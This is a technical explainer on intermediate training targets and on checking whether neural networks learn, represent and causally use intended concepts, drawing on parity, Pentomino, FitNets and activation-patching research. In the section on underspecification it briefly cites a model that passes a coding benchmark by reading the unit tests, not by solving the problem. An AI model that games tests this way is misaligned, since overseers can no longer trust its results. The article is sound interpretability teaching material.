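# Intermediate training targets and what neural networks learn internally

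## What is an intermediate target, and where can it be applied?

An intermediate target is a training signal on a step, concept or internal state that comes before a neural network's final answer. Most training uses only the final answer. A program adjusts the network so that its output for a given input moves closer to the correct one. This is called end-to-end training, and unlike training with an intermediate target, it does not directly constrain how the network gets from input to output. With an intermediate target, a network learning to say whether a photograph shows more dogs than cats might also have to report the number of dogs during training.

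People use intermediate targets for two purposes: to get a network to learn a task that it would otherwise learn slowly or not at all, and to get it to compute its answers the way its designers intended. A network can learn the task with the help of a target and still compute its answers another way, so success at one purpose is poor evidence of success at the other.

The idea is older than its use in machines. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a spot by "shaping" their behaviour. He fed a bird for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for pecking it. For neural networks, *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Suddarth and Kergosien (1990) with proposing an auxiliary task to help a network train. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, extended learning from examples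 to learning from "hints", meaning any information that people already have about the function being learned. In the narrower sense that is useful here, a hint is a label for a concept that the solution needs. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* describes this case, in which a network has to explicitly learn a feature useful to its main task.

### A small task

In a problem called sparse parity, a network must learn to tell whether the number of 1s in a few chosen positions of a bit string is odd. For example, the string might have 40 bits, of which only the 4th, 17th and 30th affect the answer. The training data contains strings and their correct answers, but doesn't mark which positions count. The problem is hard to learn because flipping any one of the three bits flips the answer, so on random strings a network that has identified only two of the positions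 still does no better than chance.

A neural network takes the string as 40 numbers and passes them through layers, which are rows of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and (in the most common design) outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In this example, the last unit produces a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "odd".

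The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is. If the correct answer is 1 and the output is 0.6, one common loss is the squared difference, 0.16. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The network's method for computing its output results from these adjustments and is not written by hand.

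### Adding a term to the loss

Someone who knows how to solve the task can see a useful halfway point: the parity of just the 4th and 17th bits. Call it *s*. It is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that has *s* needs only to combine it with the 30th bit. So the designer attaches an extra output unit to a hidden layer, scores that unit against the true value of *s*, and trains on the total:

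$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{intermediate}}$$

Here $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the error on the final answer and $L_{\text{intermediate}}$, the auxiliary loss, is the error on *s*. The designer picks λ, which is zero or greater and sets how much the error on *s* counts relative to the error on the answer. Suppose the answer's loss is 0.16 and the extra unit outputs 0.3 where *s* is 0, a squared error of 0.09. With λ at 0.5, the total is 0.16 + 0.045, or 0.205. Setting λ to 0 gives plain end-to-end training. If λ is very large, gradient descent will mostly reduce the error on *s* and may do little to improve the answer.

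λ also scales the target's effect on the weight updates. If a weight affects both outputs, its update depends on the gradient of the answer's error plus λ times the gradient of the target's error. If a weight affects only the final answer, the target contributes nothing to its update. When some setting of the weights brings both errors to zero, that setting is optimal for every positive λ, so λ changes the path that training takes but not which settings are optimal.

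In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) train against unwanted internal concepts by adding to the task loss λ times a measure of how far the network violates a rule. They note that a finite λ need not enforce the rule exactly. The trained network can still violate the rule somewhat if doing so lowers the task loss enough.

### Four places for a target

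A label on a hidden layer is only one option. On the parity task the four main ones look like this:

- The order of the training tasks: the network practises on one chosen bit, then on the parity of two, then on all three, which makes a curriculum.
- A label on a hidden layer: the extra output unit has to report *s* (in the Pentomino experiment, an image task, the labels named the shape in each part of the picture).
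- The written steps: a language model writes down the running parity after each chosen bit before it writes its answer, and training scores those steps.
- The form or causal role of an internal state: training penalises the network if someone alters its internal value of *s* and the answer does not change accordingly.

The formula fits some of these better than others. A curriculum doesn't have to add a term, since it changes which examples go into $L_{\text{answer}}$ and when. Written steps, or chain of thought, make the intermediate result part of the output, so anyone can read it and the model can use it as input for the next step. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that such steps help with parity. Grading the steps is called process supervision, while outcome supervision grades only the result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes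 outcome supervision as optimising local components "based on an overall feedback signal".

A target on causal role differs from the other targets because it concerns the link between an internal state and the answer. A label on a hidden layer requires only that *s* be present in that layer. Fel and colleagues draw a similar line between the concepts a model expresses and the concepts it relies on. In their example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should stay the same if only the gender changes.

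### Same training answers, different computations

Suppose the 9th bit happens to be 1 in every training string whose answer is "odd" and 0 in all the others. Network A computes the parity of the three chosen bits, while network B copies the 9th bit. Both get every training answer right, with equal loss. On new strings where the 9th bit is random, network A is still always right, but network B is right half the time.

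Intended cognition is the internal computation that designers want a network to use to produce its answers, as opposed to another computation that gives the same answers in training. Network A has it and network B does not, but $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the same for both. If anything, gradient descent will find B sooner, since copying a bit is much easier than combining three. Fel and colleagues treat this as a case of underspecification, in which the objective does not determine how a model should solve the task. Their more practical example is a coding benchmark, where a model that solves the problem and one that reads the unit tests may both pass and receive the same reward. The research agenda *Developmental cognitive interpretability* uses the term "behavioural degeneracy" for the same problem with motives, where one behaviour fits several conflicting motivations.

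The accident with the 9th bit keeps the example simple, but real networks can fit the same training data and still differ on new data without it. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks on 1,000 strings of 40 bits, only three of which mattered in each string. Early on, a network got the training strings right but was at chance on new ones. Much later, with no new data, its accuracy on new strings jumped to 100%. By then, six or eight of its thousand units controlled the answers, and this subnetwork was largely distinct from the units that had dominated before.

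Testing new inputs does not always reveal that two networks compute differently, though. Merrill and colleagues also write out several networks that compute three-bit parity correctly on every possible input. One has eight units, each of which detects one of the eight three-bit patterns. Another has four units and uses the sum of the three bits. Because both are always correct, testing their answers cannot tell them apart. This hardly matters for parity, since anyone can check all eight patterns. On a task with too many inputs to list, two computations that agree on every test so far may still disagree on an input that matters, and checking more answers is a slow way to find out.

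### Learned, decodable, causally used

A designer who has trained a network with *s* as a target can ask three questions about it. Did the network learn the task, so that it answers new strings correctly? Is *s* decodable, meaning that someone can read it from the activations? Is *s* causally used, meaning that the network uses *s* to produce its answer?

The first requires only a set of fresh strings. For the second, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from activations. They freeze the network, record its hidden activations on many strings, train the probe to predict *s* from them, and test it on new strings. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that this does not mean the network depends on it.

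A probe's success in reading *s* from a hidden layer may not even mean that the network computed *s*. A probe that only takes a weighted sum and applies a threshold cannot get *s* reliably from the raw bits; on random strings it will be right at most three times in four. If such a probe reads *s* almost perfectly from a hidden layer, the layers below have done some of the computation. But a probe with hidden layers of its own could learn to compute *s* straight from the input, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using simple probes, along with a control in which a probe of the same kind learns random labels. If the control probe does nearly as well, the original accuracy is weak evidence that the network computed *s*.

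Putting a label on a hidden layer makes *s* decodable almost automatically, because the extra output unit is in effect a probe trained together with the network. Once the auxiliary loss is low, *s* can be read from the layer, at least on inputs like those in training. But a low loss doesn't show whether the network uses *s* to compute its final answer. A few hidden units could carry *s* to the extra output while other units compute the answer from the 9th bit, and both losses would still be zero.

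### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses *s*, researchers change *s* inside the network and see how the answer changes. The standard method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Other names for it include causal tracing and interchange intervention, the latter of which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat as a synonym for "activation patch". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method to non-experts with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Replacing one internal state with the corresponding state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the completion to "Paris".

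On the parity task, activation patching takes three runs. First, the researcher runs the network on a source string and saves the activations that seem to hold *s*. Next, they run it on a target string to see its ordinary answer. Finally, they run it on the target string again, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones.

| Run | Chosen bits | *s* | 30th bit | Answer if the network uses *s* |
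|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | odd |
| Target | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | odd |
| Target, with *s* from the source | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | even |

Both strings give "odd" in an ordinary run, but the intended computation predicts "even" for the mixture. If "even" comes out, the patched activations cannot simply have carried the source's answer across. If the network ignores *s* and copies the 9th bit, the patch will not change the answer. For a variable to be "causally used" in the sense that matters for intended cognition, changing it must change the output in the specific way the intended computation predicts.

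In practice, a network may not use information that a probe can decode, and may use information that a probe decodes poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both in an image model that counts simple shapes. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the token that summarises the whole image, yet patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. A probe read the count poorly from the parts of the image that contained objects in the middle layers, but patching those parts there could flip the answer. This was one small model on an artificial task, so the result shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how often. For a model answering true or false, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe weighs heavily are readouts that do not drive the behaviour, although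 some features consistently affected both the readout and the behaviour.

Patching also has weaknesses. Swapping too many activations carries over the whole source answer along with *s*, while swapping too few leaves part of *s* behind. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Barez and colleagues point out, networks often have redundant pathways, and a second copy of *s* elsewhere could preserve the original answer. A changed answer is evidence about only one place in the network and one pair of inputs, so researchers repeat the swap across layers, positions and many pairs. On the parity task, some of those pairs should share the same value of *s*, because the intended computation predicts that patching between them will change nothing.

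## Did hints make an unlearnable task learnable?

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) describe an image task on which most standard machine learning methods did no better than guessing. With hints, a neural network got almost every new image right. They first presented the work in 2013, which matters because researchers became much better at training deep networks over the next few years.

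Each image is 64×64 black and white pixels and contains three pentominoes, which are shapes made of five squares. There are ten kinds, and a mirror image counts as a different kind. The generating program rotates each shape by a random multiple of 90 degrees, draws it at single or double size, and centres it in its own block of an 8×8 grid, so the shapes never overlap. The task is to decide whether all three shapes are the same kind. Guessing gets about half the images right.

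A person would probably identify each shape and then check whether the three match. Gülçehre and Bengio built a network with one part for each of these steps. The lower part is a small network that processes each of the 64 blocks of 8×8 pixels separately, using the same weights. For each block, it outputs 11 numbers, one per kind of shape and one for "empty". The upper part takes all 704 numbers and outputs yes or no. Between the two parts, a standardisation step rescales each number to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over a batch of images.

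With hints, they first trained the lower part to identify the shape in each block, which took a single pass through 40,000 images. They then trained the upper part on the lower part's outputs, using only the yes-or-no answers. Without hints, they trained both parts of the same architecture together on the yes-or-no answers alone, trying 120 combinations of settings.

The table gives the error on new images. It includes three standard methods for comparison: an ordinary fully connected network, a convolutional network (which scans the image with small filters) and a support vector machine (a classifier that isn't a neural network).

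| Method | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Same network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Larger two-part network without hints | – | – | 6.7% |
| Fully connected network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional network | 49.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% |
| Support vector machine | 50.2% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

Hints clearly helped a lot, but "unlearnable" is too strong a word for the task. Without hints, the two-part network's error fell by about two thirds when the training set doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 images, and a larger, carefully tuned version nearly halved it again. Gülçehre and Bengio don't claim that the task is impossible without hints, and they list as an open question whether a network could reach zero error with more training time or a different design.

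### Which part of the task was hard?

Gülçehre and Bengio tested the comparison separately from shape recognition by replacing the pixels with symbols. In the easiest version, the input specified the shape in each block. A network with one hidden layer learned this task perfectly after a few passes through the data, so the comparison is easy once the shapes are identified. Neural networks also made no errors when the input had separate bits for the kind of shape, its rotation and its size, although a support vector machine still got 35.6% of new cases wrong.

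The task became harder when each of the 80 combinations of kind, rotation and size had its own symbol. The symbols don't show that two of them, such as 12 and 15, represent the same shape at different angles. A network with one common type of hidden unit fitted its training data perfectly but got 22.5% of new cases wrong. Another network, with a more flexible type of unit, stayed at chance for about 120 iterations, then began to improve and eventually solved the task.

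The task seems to be hard because the network has to compare many different objects, not because the shapes vary in rotation and size. In another control, Gülçehre and Bengio kept the 80 symbols but counted two objects as the same only if their symbols were identical. The network no longer had to ignore rotation or size, yet its error was about the same, at 25.8%. The hints named the shapes, which reduced the number of different objects to compare to ten.

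They also tried to get the lower part to discover the shapes without labels, using unsupervised pre-training, in which a network learns to reconstruct or model its inputs before it trains on the answers. Every version using autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) ended at about 50% error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those runs left out the standardisation step, without which the two-part network did no better than chance even with hints.

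A different pre-training method, the restricted Boltzmann machine, is a better test. Gülçehre and Bengio kept the standardisation step, and all the trained machine's samples were valid pentominoes. A network that started from its weights reached 0% error on the training images but was still at chance on new ones. Evidently a lower layer can model the shapes well without sorting them as the task requires.

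The no-hint network might also have lacked data. To test this, Gülçehre and Bengio trained it on a stream of newly generated images that never repeated, so memorising them would not help. A network with standardisation had an error of 27.5% after 1,046,000 images, and one without it had an error of 50.1% after 1,580,000. They conclude that the difficulty comes at least partly from optimisation, the search for good weights, and not only from a shortage of examples.

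The 27.5% is a poor guide to how well a network can learn without hints, though. The same kind of network reached 12.4% after twenty passes through 80,000 images, or 1.6 million presentations, and fresh images should be at least as useful as repeated ones. The streaming network also had a larger lower part, with 18 outputs per block instead of 11, so the two runs are not exactly comparable.

### What did the hints contribute?

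The networks trained with and without hints had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the gap between them. In a further run, Gülçehre and Bengio trained a network with hints for one pass through 40,000 images, and then on the answers alone. Its error on new images was 39% after the pass with hints and zero by the 18th pass. So the network could represent a perfect solution, and ordinary training could find one from a good enough starting point.

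Training the two parts separately is not the whole explanation either. In another experiment, both parts trained together on a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda \cdot L_{\text{hints}} + (1-\lambda) \cdot L_{\text{answer}}$$

They began with λ at 1, so that only the hints counted, and lowered it to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. The network still learned faster than one without hints and, unlike that network, did not overfit.

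In the main comparison, the no-hint network reached 0% error on the training images at all three data sizes, so gradient descent had found a solution, but it worked badly on new images. The term "optimisation difficulty" could be misleading here, because it suggests that the network got stuck with a high training loss. Gülçehre and Bengio accept that hints both make the loss easier to reduce and steer the network towards solutions that generalise.

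The experiment does much less to show whether the hints helped because they taught the right concept or because they gave the network more information. With 40,000 images, training on answers alone uses 40,000 yes-or-no labels. The hints add 64 labels per image, or 2.56 million, of which 120,000 name a shape. Gülçehre and Bengio do not report a control in which the lower part gets just as many labels for something irrelevant, such as the rotation of each shape. If those labels also helped, some of the benefit would come from extra supervision of the lower layers rather than from the concept of shape.

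The architecture also contains much of the designers' knowledge. It divides the image into the same blocks that the image generator uses, and it applies the same detector to each one. This structure alone seems to help a lot, since the fully connected network stayed at chance even with 320,000 images. Gülçehre and Bengio did not give hints to a network without this structure, so their results don't show whether hints alone would have been enough.

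### Solving it without hints

Networks trained on the answers alone soon improved. *Knowledge Matters* reports 31.85% as the lowest error for a fully connected network with 80,000 images. *Mollifying Networks* (2016) reduced this to 24.85% with a deep network and a training method designed for networks that are hard to optimise.

Two years later, Ramapuram and Webb solved the task in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018). Their small, fully connected network had hidden layers of 32, 64, 12, 32 and 8 units and no built-in division into blocks. They used four techniques that had become common: batch normalisation (a form of standardisation between layers), a smoother type of unit, the Adam optimiser, and Xavier initialisation, which scales the random starting weights to the size of each layer. The error was 1% with 80,000 training images, and with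 486,000 the network classified every test image correctly.

Ramapuram and Webb also trained a copy of the original no-hint model, and it made progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Gülçehre and Bengio had stopped their main no-hint runs after twenty passes. Ramapuram and Webb describe the model as fully connected, so their copy may lack the original's division into blocks, but the result still suggests that the original runs failed partly because they were too short.

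So the answer to Gülçehre and Bengio's open question is yes. Hints still reduce error when the number of images is the same, from 1% to 0.01% at 80,000 images, although each image used for training with hints came with 64 extra labels.

General techniques did not solve the problem on every task. Ramapuram and Webb then proposed a harder task, All-Pairs, in which a network has to say whether all the symbols in an image can be split into matching pairs. With eight symbols of four kinds, ResNet-34, a standard image network, averaged 78.8% accuracy after training on up to 100 million images. Ramapuram and Webb reached 100% without symbol labels by changing the architecture. Their network measures how well each part of the image matches a set of learned types and adds up the results over the whole image, which roughly counts each symbol. An architecture suited to counting thus made this task learnable,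 as hints had done for the Pentomino task. With fourteen symbols of seven kinds, no model they tried reached 100%.

A later result suggests another reason why the early networks failed. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) studied how much a network's hidden activations change during training. The activations change a lot and adapt to the task in "rich" training, but stay close to their random starting values in "lazy" training, where the network mostly learns how to combine them. Changing a single number, which scales the output and the learning rate, moves a network between rich and lazy training. In a rich network trained to compare two inputs, some hidden units come to weight the inputs in opposite ways. Identical inputs cancel out in those units, so activity there is evidence that the inputs differ.

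Tong and Pehlevan trained a plain network with one hidden layer on a version of the Pentomino task with two shapes instead of three. The network learned the task without hints or a curriculum, provided that training was rich enough, and it could compare shapes that had never appeared in training. That makes the test harder than the original, which uses the same ten kinds of shape in training and testing. But it is much easier in other ways, because the images were usually only 14×14 pixels and the shapes did not vary in size. The result makes it plausible that the early failures had a lot to do with how researchers set up training, but it isn't a rerun of the 2013 experiment.

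### Culture as a source of hints

Gülçehre and Bengio designed the task to test an idea about how people learn. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) assumes that a brain learns through small changes to its synapses that gradually improve its predictions and rewards. Such a learner can get stuck in what he calls an effective local minimum, where it makes no visible progress even though much better solutions exist. He expects this most with abstract concepts, because they need many layers of processing and deep networks were difficult to train.

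Yet people do learn abstract concepts. Genes may provide a good starting point for some of them, such as faces, which newborns can detect. But many concepts people use today are too recent for evolution to have built in. One person also cannot copy a concept into another's brain synapse by synapse, because what each synapse's strength means depends on many other synapses.

Bengio's answer, the guided learning hypothesis, is that other people supply the hints. Suppose a parent names something in a scene that a child is also looking at. If the child's brain tries to predict what it hears as well as what it sees, the word acts as a training signal that pushes the higher layers towards a representation that can predict it. The parent's word plays the same role as the label on a block in the Pentomino task. Bengio also argues that, over generations, people recombine and pass on useful concepts,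 so a culture can find ideas that a lone learner would almost certainly miss.

The Pentomino result fits this story but is fairly weak support for it. It shows that a learner using gradient descent can benefit greatly from hints about intermediate concepts, but it provides no evidence that brains learn by anything like gradient descent. Ramapuram and Webb also later solved the task with better training techniques, so it is no longer an example of something a lone learner could not discover.

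The task is also an odd stand-in for the abstractions that people learn from culture. Gülçehre and Bengio remark in a footnote that people don't seem to need to learn the shape categories to solve it, although they already know a lot about shapes. Tong and Pehlevan review reports that honeybees, crows and parrots have succeeded on same-different tasks, and that infants who cannot yet talk are sensitive to sameness. Some researchers attribute the animals' success to perceptual shortcuts, and one has argued that real competence may require language or training with symbols. If the reports are right, noticing that two things are the same doesn't depend on a teacher. The hypothesis is more plausible for something like the Riemann integral, Bengio's own example of a very abstract concept.

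### Hints from another network

The Pentomino hints required someone who already knew which concept would help. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas, Bengio and colleagues, 2015) took its hints from a trained network instead. The goal was to train a "student" network that was deeper than its "teacher" but had far fewer weights. An existing method, knowledge distillation, trains a student to match both the teacher's output probabilities and the correct labels. This helped, but very deep students were still hard to train.

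So Romero and colleagues first trained the lower half of the student to predict the activations in the teacher's middle layer. For an image $x$, let $u(x)$ be the teacher's activations at that layer and $v(x)$ the student's. The student's layer is usually narrower, so a small extra network $r$ translates between them:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(x) - r(v(x)) \rVert^2$$

This stage adjusted $r$ and the student's lower half but left the teacher unchanged. Romero and colleagues then discarded $r$ and trained the whole student by distillation, without further hints. As in the Pentomino run with one pass of hints, the intermediate target affected only where the main training started.

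On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student reached 91.61% accuracy, compared with 90.18% for its 5-layer teacher, which had more than three times as many weights. In a separate comparison with a small, fixed computing budget, ordinary training on the labels failed beyond 5 layers and distillation failed beyond 7. With hints, an 11-layer network trained successfully and beat the 5-layer one by 3.4 percentage points.

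Using a teacher's middle layer as a hint doesn't require anyone to name a concept, so the method is far more general than labelling shapes by hand. For the same reason, the designers don't know what they are training the student to represent. If the teacher's middle layer contains a shortcut, the hint will pass that on too.

A control in the same paper shows that an extra target in the middle of a network doesn't always help. When Romero and colleagues used the photograph's correct class as the middle layer's hint, the student failed to learn in every variant they tried. Using the class labels as targets for every layer did work, but accuracy was only 88.2%. Romero and colleagues suggest that a middle layer trained to predict the class may discard details that later layers could have used. A middle layer trained to match the teacher's activations has less need to settle on a class that early.

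As with the Pentomino task, other researchers soon succeeded without the hints. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) changed the architecture so that each layer outputs a mixture of its input and a transformed version of that input, in proportions the network learns. Information can then pass through many layers almost unchanged. They trained a 19-layer network of about the same size as the student directly on the labels and got 92.24% accuracy.

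Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, kept the student's architecture and changed how training began. Romero and colleagues had drawn the starting weights at random from between −0.005 and 0.005. When weights are too small, the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the updates are tiny, so the network barely changes. Mishkin and Matas instead rescaled each layer's starting weights until the variance of its output was one. Without a teacher, the network reached 93.94% accuracy. Xavier initialisation, which dates from 2010, gave 91.75%, slightly above the result with hints. Mishkin and Matas also shifted the training images at random, which Romero and colleagues did not report doing, so part of the improvement may come from that, but the network that had seemed to need a teacher could still learn from the labels alone.

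Hints from a hidden layer remain useful for networks that are hard to train for other reasons. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) trains a network on its task while aligning its hidden activations with those of a guide network. The paper tries this on several networks, including a fully connected one with 50 blocks of layers and a version of the image network ResNet-50 without the connections that normally carry information past each block.

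## Why can gradient descent miss a solution that hints let it find?

Networks could learn the Pentomino task without hints once researchers had better training methods. Parity with a large hidden set is harder to learn without hints because the answers alone give gradient descent almost no signal to follow, as a short calculation shows.

If a hidden set of 50 positions in a string of 100 random bits determines the answer, there are about 10²⁹ possible sets. A learner could cope with that many candidates if nearly right guesses scored better than bad ones, but, as with three hidden bits, they don't. A guess that has 49 of the 50 positions right but includes bit 18 instead of bit 17 gives the right answer only when those two bits are equal, which is half the time. So a learner can't improve a guess one position at a time.

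The training data could also include the parity of one hidden pair, without identifying its two positions. A learner can then test each of only 4,950 possible pairs against that parity label, without information about the other 48 positions. Adding labels for more pairs, and then for pairs of pairs, replaces one enormous search with a series of small ones.

### What the gradient contains

Gradient descent doesn't test candidates one by one, so the number of candidates doesn't by itself prove that it fails. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this by working out how much the gradient depends on which set is hidden.

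Write the two answers as 1 and −1. Let $h(x)$ be the correct answer for string $x$ and $p(x)$ the network's output, and let the loss be half the squared difference, averaged over all strings. For any weight $w$, let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the output changes as $w$ increases. The gradient for that weight is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}[p(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,g(x)]$$

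where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over strings. The first term is the same whichever set is hidden. Everything the gradient contains about the hidden set is in the second term, which measures how well the correct answers line up with $g$.

Two different parities match on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. Geometrically, they are like perpendicular directions, and a single function $g$ can't point far along many perpendicular directions at once. If $h_S$ is the parity of set $S$, then

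$$\sum_{S} \mathbb{E}[h_S(x)\,g(x)]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$$

Suppose the right-hand side is 1. The squares on the left then add up to at most 1 across 10²⁹ sets, so their average is at most 10⁻²⁹, and a typical term is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ or less. The rest of the gradient can be of ordinary size, so the part that depends on the hidden set is about fifteen decimal places down, but the number format commonly used to train networks keeps only about seven significant digits.

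Real training also estimates the gradient from a sample of strings. With $m$ strings the sampling error is roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it would take about 10²⁹ strings to reduce the error to the size of the signal. With fewer, the updates mostly reflect random quirks of the sample. A big enough network can use those quirks to memorise its training strings, but that doesn't help it with new ones.

For the label on one hidden pair, the same bound is about 0.014, since there are 4,950 candidates instead of 10²⁹. Several thousand strings are enough to detect a signal of that size. The bound also helps to explain why Merrill and colleagues could train networks on sparse parity with answers alone, because choosing three positions out of 40 gives only 9,880 candidates.

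A network can be able to represent a solution that gradient descent fails to find. For example, a hidden layer of about 50 units is enough to compute the parity of 50 bits. On other tasks, though, a network's depth limits what it can compute in one pass.

### What "unlearnable" means

A computer can find the hidden set in well under a second by solving linear equations. Each training string gives one equation in 100 unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if its position belongs to the hidden set and 0 if not. The arithmetic tracks only whether a sum is odd or even. Slightly more than 100 strings are usually enough to determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, finds it in about a million simple operations. So the claim that this task is "unlearnable" from answers applies only to gradient descent and similar methods.

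But Gaussian elimination fails when a few of the labels are wrong, because the errors spread through the calculation. Cryptographers have built systems on the difficulty of this noisy version of the problem, whereas gradient descent fails even without noise.

The proof covers full gradient descent, which averages over all the strings, but not the usual stochastic kind, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed that a neural network can learn parity efficiently by stochastic gradient descent from a complicated, specially designed starting point. Nobody trains networks that way, and a designer who can build such a starting point has already supplied a learning algorithm by hand.

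*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) partly closes the loophole. It proves that without intermediate targets, any gradient method with limited numerical precision needs very many updates, even when it trains on a finite sample.

### Labelling every step

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that training fails without hints. They also showed that intermediate labels make the gradient's signal much stronger relative to its noise, but they didn't prove that training with these labels succeeds. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*.

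The hidden positions are the leaves of a binary tree. The first labels are the parities of neighbouring pairs of hidden bits, the next are the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer. With 8 input bits, of which 4 matter, there are two pair parities and then the final parity. With 50 hidden bits, there are 49 steps, counting the answer. During training, the labels follow the input string, and the network has to predict each one in turn. The training data includes the labels' values but doesn't directly identify the positions they came from.

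The network is a simple recurrent one that reads the sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden units at each step. To keep the mathematics manageable, Wies and colleagues train only the weights between hidden units and leave all the others at their random starting values.

During training, the network predicts each step given the correct earlier steps, even if it got them wrong itself. This is called teacher forcing. After training, the network has to use its own earlier predictions instead, so a small early mistake might spoil everything after it.

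A short lemma limits the damage. Consider any string on which the network would get every step right with the correct earlier steps in front of it. When it runs alone on that string, its first step is right, so the second step sees the same symbols as in training and is also right, and so on to the end. The final answer can be wrong only if the network would have made a mistake somewhere under teacher forcing. Hence

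$$\text{final error} \le \text{sum of the errors on the individual steps}$$

If each of the 49 steps is wrong on 0.1% of strings, the final answer is wrong on at most 4.9% of them. To guarantee a final error of at most 1%, each step can be wrong on only about 0.02% of strings. Errors can add up across steps, but the bound on the final error grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

What remains is to show that the network can learn the individual steps. Each depends on only two earlier symbols, and a very simple function combines them. If $s$ is the sum of two bits, then $2s^2 - 4s + 1$ is 1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. Wies and colleagues build on an existing theorem about recurrent networks, in which the number of updates depends on a complexity measure $\phi$. This measure grows exponentially with the number of symbols a step depends on and with the degree of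 the polynomial, but only polynomially with the length of the sequence. For an error of $\epsilon$ with a probability of failure $\delta$, the number of updates must exceed roughly

$$\left(\frac{\phi + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With the tree of labels, every step depends on two symbols through a polynomial of degree two, and $\phi$ grows only in proportion to the number of input bits, $d$. Doubling the length of the strings therefore roughly quadruples the bound. Without the labels, the answer depends directly on $d/2$ bits, $\phi$ grows exponentially, and the theorem no longer promises anything useful. That alone wouldn't show that training fails, which is why the proof also needs the result of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

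Wies and colleagues checked whether the gap also appears in a more realistic network, a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. They used strings of 8 to 256 bits. On 32 bits, where there are about 600 million candidate sets, the network did not learn after more than two million updates when trained on answers alone. With the intermediate labels, it learned easily. They counted a task as learned when accuracy on new strings passed 60%, which is a low threshold, but accuracy usually jumped from chance to above 95% very soon after.

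Kim and Suzuki prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer. With the intermediate parities in the loss and teacher forcing, a single gradient update is enough to learn the task. The model can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if extra data lets it check its intermediate steps for consistency. So teacher forcing isn't essential, at least on this task, but training needs some way to keep early mistakes from causing errors in later steps.

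### From parity to any efficient computation

The argument for parity uses only the fact that each step depends on a few earlier results, so it applies to many other computations. If a program can compute a function in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), a circuit of polynomial size can compute it too. Each gate in the circuit takes a few bits and outputs one. Wies and colleagues label the output of every gate, order the gates so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and apply the same theorem. With enough intermediate labels, a neural network can therefore efficiently learn any function computable in polynomial time, a class called P.

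To label every gate on every training example, someone must already have a circuit that solves the problem. The theorem therefore shows only that a network can learn a procedure from a complete record of its steps, not that it can discover one. The learner's task is also fairly easy, because it only has to find which few earlier symbols each gate reads and what the gate does with them. A program could do the same by trying every combination. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle back to work by Rivest and Sloan in 1988, long before anyone used it to train language models.

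It is much less clear how few intermediate labels would be enough. The parity proof uses a number of them proportional to the length of the string, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage. This question matters more to designers than the case with full labels, because they usually know a few useful concepts, such as the shapes in the Pentomino task, but not a circuit for the whole computation. The networks in the theorem also output their intermediate steps when in use, though later proofs show that networks can sometimes be trained to carry out these steps internally.

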